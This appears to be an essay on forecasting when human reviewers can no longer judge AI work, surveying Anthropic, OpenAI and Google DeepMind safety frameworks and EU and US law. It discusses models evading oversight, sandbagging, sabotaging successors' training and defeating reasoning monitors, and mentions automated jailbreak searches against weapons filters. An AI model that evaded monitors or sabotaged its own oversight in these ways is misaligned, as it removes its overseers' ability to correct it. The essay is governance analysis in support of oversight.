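The best current models are well past these levels. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours, though with a very wide margin of error. Assuming a doubling every four months, models would have passed 3.4 hours around November 2025 and reached 16 hours about two months after the estimate. A developer that expected failure at 16 hours would have had to start working on the problem in autumn 2025, when its reviewers might still have been doing well.

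### Sudden gains

The calculation fails if capability jumps. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, places models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark was released in March 2026. The foundation's later posts on individual models report that the best score rose to 30.2% on 24 July, by Claude Opus 5, and to 62.7% on 3 September, by GPT-6 Astra.

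A forecaster in March had only scores below 1% and no good reason to expect 30% by July. The rise from July to September was easier to predict, at least on one scale. A straight line through the March and July log-odds gives between 60% and 68% for September, depending on the exact day in March, and the actual score falls in that range. The same method applied to the percentages gives about 40%, which is far too low. But a forecaster in July would have had to guess which scale to use, because two points can't show which is right.

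The software around a model can produce a jump as well. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. A developer could therefore cross its starting level by changing a model's tools, without training a new model, so it should repeat its measurements after such changes too.

These scores measure what models can do. People can presumably still check the results, since they can solve every environment themselves, so a jump on a benchmark doesn't mean that human evaluation has failed. But a jump can make the expected date of failure months earlier. If the developer has tied its plan to measured capability instead of the calendar, most jumps will only make the plan start sooner. The dangerous case is a single release that goes from below 3.4 hours to above 16, which would amount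 to nine months of normal progress. Testing unfinished versions of a model during training would make such a surprise less likely.

### Real work and missing answers

A forecast from experiments may put the failure too early or too late for real work. Models often do worse in practice than on benchmarks. METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed a benchmark's tests. If the models' real ability lags behind their measured time horizon, the failure will come later than forecast. But reviewers also do worse in practice, which would bring the failure forward. In an experiment, they have a set number of minutes and know that they are looking for flaws, while reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied increasingly approved changes without comment. It would be unsafe to assume that the two errors cancel out. Planting a few flaws in ordinary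 work, where reviewers don't expect them, would directly measure how well reviewers do in practice.

The lack of ground truth is harder to deal with, because it gets worse as the failure approaches. If new models produce more of the flaws that nobody has found, the measured detection rate can hold steady while the true rate falls, and the forecast will look accurate for several model generations.

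Dividing a difficult judgement into smaller ones doesn't necessarily produce answers to score against. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* notes that experts may still disagree about a single part, such as how much one experiment reveals about scheming. According to the paper, the division is useful as long as people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but how far they do so in alignment research is an open question.

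Developers can get around part of the problem by first forecasting when weaker reviewers will fail. Newly hired engineers will stop finding flaws in a model's code before experienced ones do, and the experienced ones can check their reviews. The developer could forecast when the new engineers will fail, see whether it was right, and then do the same for engineers with five years' experience, using its best specialists to check the reviews. This is the sandwiching design that Bowman and colleagues used, repeated over several generations of models. If the method keeps predicting these failures correctly, there is some reason to believe its forecast for the specialists themselves, whose reviews nobody can check. If it doesn't, the developer learns this while better judges are still available.

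## What do developers' safety plans say about it now?

Neither Anthropic's current policy nor the framework OpenAI adopted in 2025 includes a forecast of when human evaluation will fail, though a developer that had one would presumably put it in its safety plan. Both companies instead name capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could help cause severe harm, and set out what should happen when a model reaches them. Google DeepMind comes closest to naming the failure, in a passage about models whose reasoning people can no longer monitor.

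### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two are about chemical and biological weapons. One of these covers helping people with basic technical training make known types, and the other covers replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The remaining two thresholds are about AI systems that act on their own or do research, so they are more directly relevant to human evaluation.

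The misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. A developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that its systems won't carry out such sabotage. Early on, the argument can rest mainly on what the models can't do. Later it will probably also need code review, monitoring, and evidence about how the models tend to behave. Anthropic doesn't state how many flaws the code reviewers must catch, or when it would stop counting their approval as evidence.

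A model crosses the threshold for automated research and development (R&D) if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

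Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement overall. A year at double the rate would then bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because progress also depends on other things, such as computing power.

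Anthropic comes closest to addressing the failure of human evaluation in its recommendations for this threshold. It warns that AI systems might by then be doing much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments, and might also be good at deceiving people and obscuring evidence. It therefore recommends very high standards of evidence and careful analysis of whether AI systems may have manipulated much of the key evidence. These recommendations address dishonest systems better than the honest but mistaken ones that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, because a search for manipulation wouldn't reveal an honest mistake.

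Anthropic also says it may make sense to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, which would trigger less demanding versions of the same safeguards. It gives no example, but a measured drop in how many flaws reviewers find could serve as one.

### Arguments instead of tests

Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be necessary. It recommends that developers instead present strong arguments for safety, which leaves them free to choose their tests. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. It hopes its recommendations will become more specific over time.

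For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out the policy, decide whether the company's own risk assessment is good enough. They have to combine many kinds of evidence into one verdict, and Carlsmith is more optimistic about this task than Bowkis and colleagues are. Under the policy, they receive feedback from staff and sometimes from outsiders, but the policy includes no test of how often such verdicts are wrong.

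The policy once committed Anthropic to more. The first version, from 2023, used evaluations specified in advance and required the company to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It also included a sixfold testing buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of training methods. The buffer was meant to give warning before a model reached a dangerous level, much as a developer would start replacing its human reviewers before they fail.

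In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the buffer and the evaluations specified in advance. It argued that predefined tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It also thought the science of evaluation was too immature to predict confidently how large a buffer should be. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer and had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It thought the risk was minimal while capabilities improved smoothly, but wrote that it might need quantitative predictions later. In March 2025, it also dropped the commitment to define the next level's tests, because capabilities don't naturally arrive in separate levels.

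These are reasonable objections to deciding years in advance how to test models. They apply less to tests of human reviewers, because people change much more slowly than models and a developer can keep planting the same kinds of flaw. But the flaws would have to resemble each new model's mistakes, so Anthropic's complaint that tests go out of date would still partly apply.

In February 2026, under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic did respond to a judgement that was becoming unreliable. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its R&D thresholds, but acknowledged that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk with this statement. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier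 model that was clearly more capable.

Anthropic had tied extra work to a capability level it could recognise because it no longer fully trusted its assessment of another level. An advance statement about human evaluation could work the same way. But Anthropic promised the extra work after the difficulty had appeared, and the difficulty was in judging a model's capabilities rather than its outputs.

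### When Anthropic would delay a model

Even crossing the R&D threshold doesn't always oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy commits it to delay development and deployment in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model past the threshold, or will soon, and has clear evidence that nobody else is about to catch up, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

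In the intermediate case, the race is close and some competitors can't make a strong argument. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay here, although the company writes that it would strongly consider doing so. If its reviewers could no longer judge a model's work in such a race, Anthropic would have to describe the resulting risk in its public reports, but it could continue.

Anthropic sometimes slows down when no threshold requires it. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to new models, lasting until January. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. Amodei said the decision was not connected to particular incidents.

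### What the roadmap hands to AI

The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it intends to pursue but doesn't treat as firm commitments. Anthropic says it is plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The roadmap, last updated on 19 October 2026, does not forecast how well people could judge that work.

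Several of the goals shift checking from people to AI. By January 2027, Anthropic wants to have complete central records of its critical AI development work, with AI searching them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also wants a system by then that can investigate attacks on its products with little or no human involvement. Using AI this way is a sensible response to the shortage of reviewing time, but the published goals include no target for how much misconduct the AI's searches must find.

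Anthropic has compared people with AI on one checking task. Since at least 2025, outsiders have competed for rewards by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model ignore its restrictions. Anthropic built an automatic system to do the same and tested both against the filters that block help with biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of filter, the automatic system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests took weeks to months. Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself. Still, this kind of evidence could justify handing a task over to AI, because it is relatively easy to confirm that a jailbreak works. Confirming that a search of development records found all the misconduct in them is much harder.

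Another goal shows what can go wrong without such confirmation. Anthropic's *Previous goals* includes a plan to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards against Claude's constitution, looking for egregious inconsistencies "in ways that Claude itself can detect". In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it no longer runs this check routinely because it had found nothing that existing reviews weren't already catching. A recent repeat on a sample of data also flagged nothing.

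The data may well have been clean, but a checker that misses the same problems as the existing reviews could produce the same result. Anthropic doesn't mention, in its account of the decision, planting known inconsistencies in the sample to test for this. It did test its wider alignment assessments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It has now retired the whole alignment goal, except for a plan to keep the public constitution up to date, while it considers a replacement. It still expects to have systematic alignment audits in place when AI can automate research.

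### A threshold that Anthropic may already have crossed

Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), gives a structured argument that the risk from misaligned models is low, and lists four limitations of that argument. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities or behaviour might change suddenly with scale, they might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and some misalignment that appears only in particular situations might be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Each would make people's judgement of a model less reliable, but the list does not include limits in people's own ability to judge models.

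The report also includes a section where Claude reviews the risk assessment. Under the policy, AI would take on a large role in risk analysis at the automated R&D threshold, which Anthropic did not think it had reached. One review is only a small part of the analysis, but a model was already commenting on an assessment that covered models like itself.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations of automated R&D had saturated, meaning they no longer registered improvements. The company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

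METR then spent 11 weeks examining the claim with unusually deep access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, the public learned of it almost four months later, about as long as models have recently taken to double their time horizon.

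The question was hard to settle partly because METR's main measurement was just below the threshold of 2, with wide uncertainty on both sides. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Settling the question also requires a judgment about how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR's best guess was about 80%, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

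Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic seems to have already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's statement in August and Cotra's in November could both be right, since newer models came out in between, but METR's finding about the July models conflicts more directly with Anthropic's view.

Readers outside the company can't easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about what it showed.

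This is a warning for anyone who wants a threshold for human evaluation. The R&D threshold has a numerical definition, and the company had employees to interview and years of benchmark scores. The company still revised the definition in July 2026 and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". A threshold based on how many planted flaws reviewers find would be easier to measure in one respect, since a developer could rerun the test as often as it liked. But deciding whether the planted flaws are realistic would take the same kind of expert judgement.

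### Who checks the risk reports

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the R&D threshold and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, so an error in that decision could remove the requirement for the review that might have caught it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, can request a review at any time, but The Next Web reported that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

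METR has reviewed sections of Anthropic's risk reports anyway, under varying terms. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers the February 2026 report. METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August argument about misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

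In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, values the roadmap and risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it won't follow in practice. An honest statement of the limits of human evaluation would fit well in the risk reports, which already have to discuss the evidence behind each risk assessment, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to include one.

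### OpenAI's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be a superhuman research agent, or OpenAI making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

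OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, and it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. An internal group of safety advisers reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which decides.

OpenAI forecast in 2023 that people would be unable to supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves, but its 2025 framework has no threshold based on that forecast. The closest equivalent is a set of research categories, which are areas OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track with thresholds. They include working autonomously for long periods, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than the model could. A model that did any of these well would be harder for people to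 evaluate, so OpenAI has identified some of what would cause human evaluation to fail, but not when it expects that to happen.

The framework also relies on automatic evaluations, because models appear too quickly for people to test each one at length. Experts carry out slower investigations to check that the automatic results make sense, but this check works only as long as the experts can judge those results.

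OpenAI has since published a Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) and *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), so the 2025 thresholds are not a complete account of its current plans.

### Google DeepMind and reasoning that people can't monitor

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses what the company calls critical capability levels. Most concern misuse or the automation of AI research, but two concern instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to work out and take steps toward a goal, including steps the people in charge wouldn't want. Google DeepMind introduced these two in February 2025 and calls this part of its approach exploratory.

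A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google DeepMind can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. At that level, the company considers it reasonable to have an automatic monitor read the model's explicit reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A model reaches the second level when the company could no longer detect or rule out the danger even by monitoring the model's outputs, including this reasoning. Google DeepMind says that further safeguards may then be warranted, and that researchers are still developing them.

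This is a close precedent for an advance statement about human evaluation. It names a method of oversight, states that the method will stop being enough for some future model, and gives the level at which that happens. A developer could set a similar pair of levels for reviewers, one at which their approval needs support from other evidence and another at which it no longer counts.

However, the precedent is about catching a model that works against its overseers, and people can fail to see that a model's reasoning is wrong even when the model is open about it. The second level is also defined by the failure of monitoring itself, so the company needs separate measurements that show when that level is approaching.

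*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, introduces five tests of whether a model can reason about oversight and get around it, and another 11 of how well it understands itself and its surroundings. None of the models tested showed a worrying level of either ability, but those models are now well behind the best. The tests also measure only the model's abilities, so a good result doesn't show how many problems the people or monitors watching it would notice.

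The company is more direct about people's limits in its research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) assume that AI abilities won't stop at the human level, and conclude that the safety of sufficiently powerful systems can't depend purely on human overseers. They propose amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge outputs, for example by pointing out flaws in each other's answers. They plan for systems as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, but don't say on which of those tasks unaided human judgement would fail first. Their conclusion is therefore a reason to prepare, but it doesn't indicate when, or at what level of AI capability, that failure would occur.

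### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) comes closest to requiring a forecast. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. For each major risk, signatories must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, with at least one tier that their models haven't reached. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate.

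One of the risks is loss of control, which the code defines as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. People who can't judge a model's outputs arguably can't direct it reliably. A signatory could therefore define a tier partly by how many flaws its reviewers miss, and would then have to forecast when its models will reach that tier. But signatories choose their own tiers, so they can comply with tiers that describe only the model's abilities.

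California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. They must also describe how they manage risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law doesn't set the thresholds or require developers to forecast when a model will cross them. It also doesn't clearly cover an agent whose work is honest but too long or difficult for anyone to check, since such an agent isn't evading oversight. Anthropic handles such obligations in separate compliance documents.

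New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's approach closely, so it too requires developers to publish a framework and lets them define the thresholds.

| Document | Does it name a level at which human evaluation fails? | What it names instead | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | No, but it warns that AI may produce and distort much of the evidence | Weapons, sabotage and automated R&D | Strong safety arguments; delay only in some competitive situations |
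| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | No | High and Critical levels for weapons, cybersecurity and self-improvement | Safeguards before deployment at High, and during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2025) | Partly: a level at which monitoring outputs no longer rules out danger | Misuse, automated AI research and instrumental reasoning | Automatic monitoring at the first level; further safeguards, still in development, at the second |
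| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Not required, but a developer could define one | Risk tiers chosen by the developer | A forecast of when models will exceed the highest tier reached |
| California, SB 53 (2026) | Not required | Thresholds for catastrophic risk, chosen by the developer | A published framework, including risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act (2027) | Not required | As in California | As in California |

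## Should a safety plan state the failure point in advance, and in what form?

A statement of when human evaluation will fail would be a kind of if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay the model if they aren't ready. For human evaluation, the "if" would be evidence that reviewers can no longer judge a model's work well enough, and the "then" would be whatever replaces their approval.

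### Who has argued for it

The general practice of stating failure points in advance has advocates. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that developers publish which observations would make it unsafe to build more capable models, which protections they consider necessary, how they will catch early warning signs, and how they plan to respond. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a supporting essay, describes the central idea as evaluation-gated scaling, in which a developer may scale up its models only if a set of tests shows that this is appropriate.

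Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the proposal, made a fuller case in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. He calls such a capability a tripwire and suggests that developers act when tests show it is near, without waiting for proof that it has arrived. Karnofsky (2024) saw significant interest in such commitments among industry leaders and governments by that December.

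No published work seems to argue directly that a safety plan should name the point at which human evaluation fails. He et al. came close by advising software companies to decide in advance which changes can skip human approval, as did Google DeepMind by naming a level at which monitoring a model's reasoning would no longer be enough. The case for going further is an inference from the reasoning behind if-then commitments, and the people who developed that reasoning haven't endorsed this use.

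### What an advance statement would add

A safety plan needs to set in advance when reviewers will be tested, because their failure may go unnoticed. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 1,000 of them flawed, and reviewers catch 90% of the flawed ones. They reject 900 and pass 100. The next model takes on harder work and produces 2,000 flawed outputs, of which reviewers catch 45%. They again reject 900 but now pass 1,100. The company sees the same number of rejections as before, and the flawed outputs that passed look good, as they did to the reviewers. If the company had committed to testing its reviewers at a certain date or level of capability, it would check them even when nothing seemed wrong.

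A published goal can also get a company to start work early. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic and had led the rewrite of its policy, says he believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on weapons questions without something very much like its earlier policy. Engineers had to build filters into the company's products, and other staff had to handle complaints about blocked requests, decide which customers to exempt and make sure that partner companies ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy made it clear that this work was a company goal. Replacing human review would probably need similar cooperation across departments.

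A written statement also lets people see when a company changes its mind. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protections. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared that clause with the new policy, which he reads as allowing Anthropic to pass the thresholds first. He could make that comparison only because the old clause was in writing. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* instead lists hypothetical commitments that people would have made in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour, and argues that models have since met or nearly met every condition on the list. That may be right, but anyone who disagrees can reply that nobody in 2020 would have agreed to those conditions.

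Outsiders can check a specific statement more easily than a general assurance. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's claims about the pace of its research and was still significantly uncertain at the end. If a company claimed that its engineers find 80% of planted errors when given 40 minutes per change, an auditor could plant some errors and count how many the engineers found. The auditor would need access to the company's review system, so the company would have to promise that access too.

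Karnofsky also argued that people who disagree about timing can agree on an if-then commitment. Those who expect a dangerous capability soon get protections soon, while those who expect it late or never have to do little more than run tests. Likewise, someone who is confident that engineers will be able to judge AI-written code for years should expect them to keep passing the test, and so has little reason to oppose it.

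### Can anyone name the failure point yet?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows where the failure point is. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks precise if-then commitments worked badly partly because it was extremely hard to set sensible thresholds years in advance. Forecasts of when human evaluation will fail have even less of a track record.

This is a good reason not to present a single date or capability level as established, but a much weaker reason to publish nothing, because a developer that relies on human review can at least measure how well its reviewers do now. If it can't, because nobody knows the right answers for that kind of task, it should say so in the plan. This admission would matter most for a model's overall safety assessment, where the developer can't plant an error and be sure that everyone would recognise it as one.

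Human evaluation also fails at different points for different classes of work, so a developer would need a separate statement for each, and a large company might need hundreds. It could reasonably start with the few classes where one missed error could do serious harm, such as changes to security software.

Karnofsky wrote in the Carnegie Endowment piece that if-then commitments suit a small number of distinct catastrophes better than risks that build up through many smaller incidents, which a developer may handle best by noticing and reacting. Human evaluation could fail gradually. Reviewers might miss 10% of errors this year, 15% next year and 25% the year after, with no obvious moment to act. But a developer can react only to a decline it is measuring, so it would still need regular tests and some idea beforehand of how much decline is too much.

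### False confidence and training to the test

A published figure can make people too confident. If a plan states that reviewers catch 80% of errors, readers may assume this covers every kind of error, including those that nobody has thought of. The developer can reduce this risk by publishing the figure's uncertainty and describing the errors it tested, though many readers will remember only the 80%.

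People may also learn to pass the test without getting better at the work. Reviewers could learn to recognise the style of whoever plants the errors, and a company under pressure could choose errors that are easy to spot. Karnofsky uses "goodharting" for a related problem, in which people who think a requirement is unreasonable try hard to meet its letter instead of its purpose. Regularly replacing the errors and having outsiders write some of them would help.

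A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that publishing detection methods, capability thresholds and escalation criteria creates training material for the systems those rules are meant to govern. The concern is serious for detailed descriptions of planted errors, because a model trained on them might learn which mistakes reviewers look for. A developer could share the planted errors only with an auditor and publish the minimum detection rate and the consequences of falling below it, which would be much less useful to a model.

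### What went wrong with Anthropic's fixed levels

Anthropic's experience suggests that a threshold can distort the judgement of whether a model has crossed it. Under the old policy, people generally understood the next capability levels to require protection against attacks by state-backed programs. Karnofsky thought Anthropic had no plausible way to achieve this in the time it was likely to have, except by pausing development, perhaps for years, or accepting restrictions with a similar effect. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these levels would have greatly damaged the company, with little public benefit in his view.

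He describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. The new risk reports are supposed to describe the level of risk, whatever it is, and he expects them to be easier to write honestly when a worrying conclusion doesn't automatically trigger a pause. GovAI also describes this incentive, and adds that the old clause about rivals would have created a second incentive to argue that a release added only a little risk even when it added a lot.

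Mowshowitz accepts that it was better for Anthropic to announce the change than to break its promises quietly later. But he thinks Karnofsky misunderstands how the promises worked. In his view, they were enforced by the anger Anthropic would face if it broke them. Goals that the company merely hopes to meet make it more likely to act, he writes, but do little to hold it to a decision it later regrets. He also worries that Anthropic will invest too little in precautions if it no longer risks having to stop.

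Karnofsky replies that embarrassment still works as a motivator. He thinks most of the old policy's force came from everyone at the company knowing that its leaders publicly supported a goal, and that the new goals can have the same effect. He thinks the best goals are ambitious but achievable, and compares the new ones to a runner's target for a race. A runner will run faster trying to beat her own record than trying to beat the world record.

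Karnofsky is right about the distortion, and his account is more credible because it reflects badly on a policy he helped design. But he works for the company that benefits from fewer constraints, and Mowshowitz has a point that a company can nearly always find reasons to revise a goal that has become burdensome. Neither argument rules out a commitment with a moderate consequence. If a failed test of reviewers meant that Anthropic had to stop all development, staff would face the pressure Karnofsky describes. If it meant that agents could no longer change security software on a reviewer's approval alone, the failure would be much easier to admit, and the company could realistically keep its promise.

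### Stale thresholds and competitors

Thresholds go out of date. Anthropic's policy changelog lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them since February 2026. A company that changes its policy this often can plausibly claim to be learning, but it could also be moving a threshold shortly before a model reaches it. Karnofsky wants people to judge each change on its merits, without a strong presumption against change. Commenters on his post replied that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

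A rule about timing would partly address both concerns. The developer could change its statement at any time, but it would have to publish its reasons, and the change would apply only to tests that hadn't yet started. It could then drop a bad threshold but couldn't choose a new one to fit a result it had already seen. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for the same reason.

The harder problem is a competitor that ignores the threshold. METR's original proposal let a developer continue in this case if it believed that rivals posed an unacceptable risk and had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, provided it told its staff, board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was based on overestimates of how clearly tests would show danger and how willing governments would be to act. He also expects that some companies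 close behind the leaders would treat one developer's pause as an opportunity.

A rival's behaviour doesn't change whether a company's own reviewers can find errors, so the company can always report the result honestly. Competition does affect how much the company will sacrifice in response, which is another reason to prefer a moderate consequence. GovAI thinks Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. A company could also promise to test its reviewers regularly. These tests might eventually help with competitors too, because Karnofsky finds that governments are much more willing to require practices that developers already follow.

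### Three forms of statement

A safety plan could state the limits of human evaluation in one of three forms, which differ mainly in who has to prove what: a fixed threshold, a range with early-warning signs, or a duty to show before each release that evaluation still works.

| Form | Example | Who carries the burden of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Human approval stops counting for a class of coding tasks when models reach a 16-hour time horizon | Below the threshold, anyone who thinks evaluation has failed; above it, anyone who thinks it still works |
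| Range with early-warning signs | The developer expects failure between 8 and 32 hours, and starts preparing if reviewers find fewer planted errors | Critics at first; the developer once a warning sign appears |
| Duty before each release | The developer releases nothing until a test shows that reviewers find enough errors | The developer, every time |

A fixed threshold is the easiest form to understand and, if the measurement is good, to enforce. It also does the most damage if it is wrong. If the threshold is a 16-hour time horizon but human evaluation fails at eight, human approval still counts as reliable under the plan while models double their time horizon, and a critic who notices has to prove the error from outside the company.

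A range more accurately reflects what the developer knows, but people can argue about whether a warning sign has appeared. Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, was concerned that without a clear line, danger could rise slowly without any one moment setting off an alarm. The developer can reduce this problem by defining each sign numerically before it starts measuring.

A duty to test reviewers before each release doesn't require a forecast of when they will fail. It resembles a safety case, the structured argument that engineers in industries such as nuclear power make to show that a system is safe enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method. Engineers develop a safety case from the start of a project until the system goes out of service, whereas AI researchers have mostly used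 one to justify releasing a finished model. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one of many steps. If a developer first tests its reviewers a week before a release, it will have no time to replace them if they fail. The duty therefore works best alongside an estimated range for the failure point, so that the developer knows when to start preparing.

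Who judges the developer's evidence matters as much as who has to supply it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic asks for a strong argument but presumably decides for itself whether it has made one. He writes that a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. They also oppose turning safety cases into rigid standards, because the right argument depends on the system and its use. A sensible compromise would be to set the test of reviewers and its pass mark in advance, and let the developer argue about everything the test doesn't cover.

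### When the evidence settles nothing

The burden of proof matters most when neither side can prove its case, a situation Karnofsky calls the "grey zone". In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections against misuse for weapons because it could no longer argue well enough that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The protections were in place throughout because Anthropic had put the burden on itself, rather than requiring critics to prove the danger first.

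Tests of reviewers have a grey zone too, and it is possible to calculate its size. Suppose reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors. Their observed rate, p, is 0.8, and the number of errors, n, is 100. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true detection rates that fit this result at the 95% confidence level, using z = 1.96:

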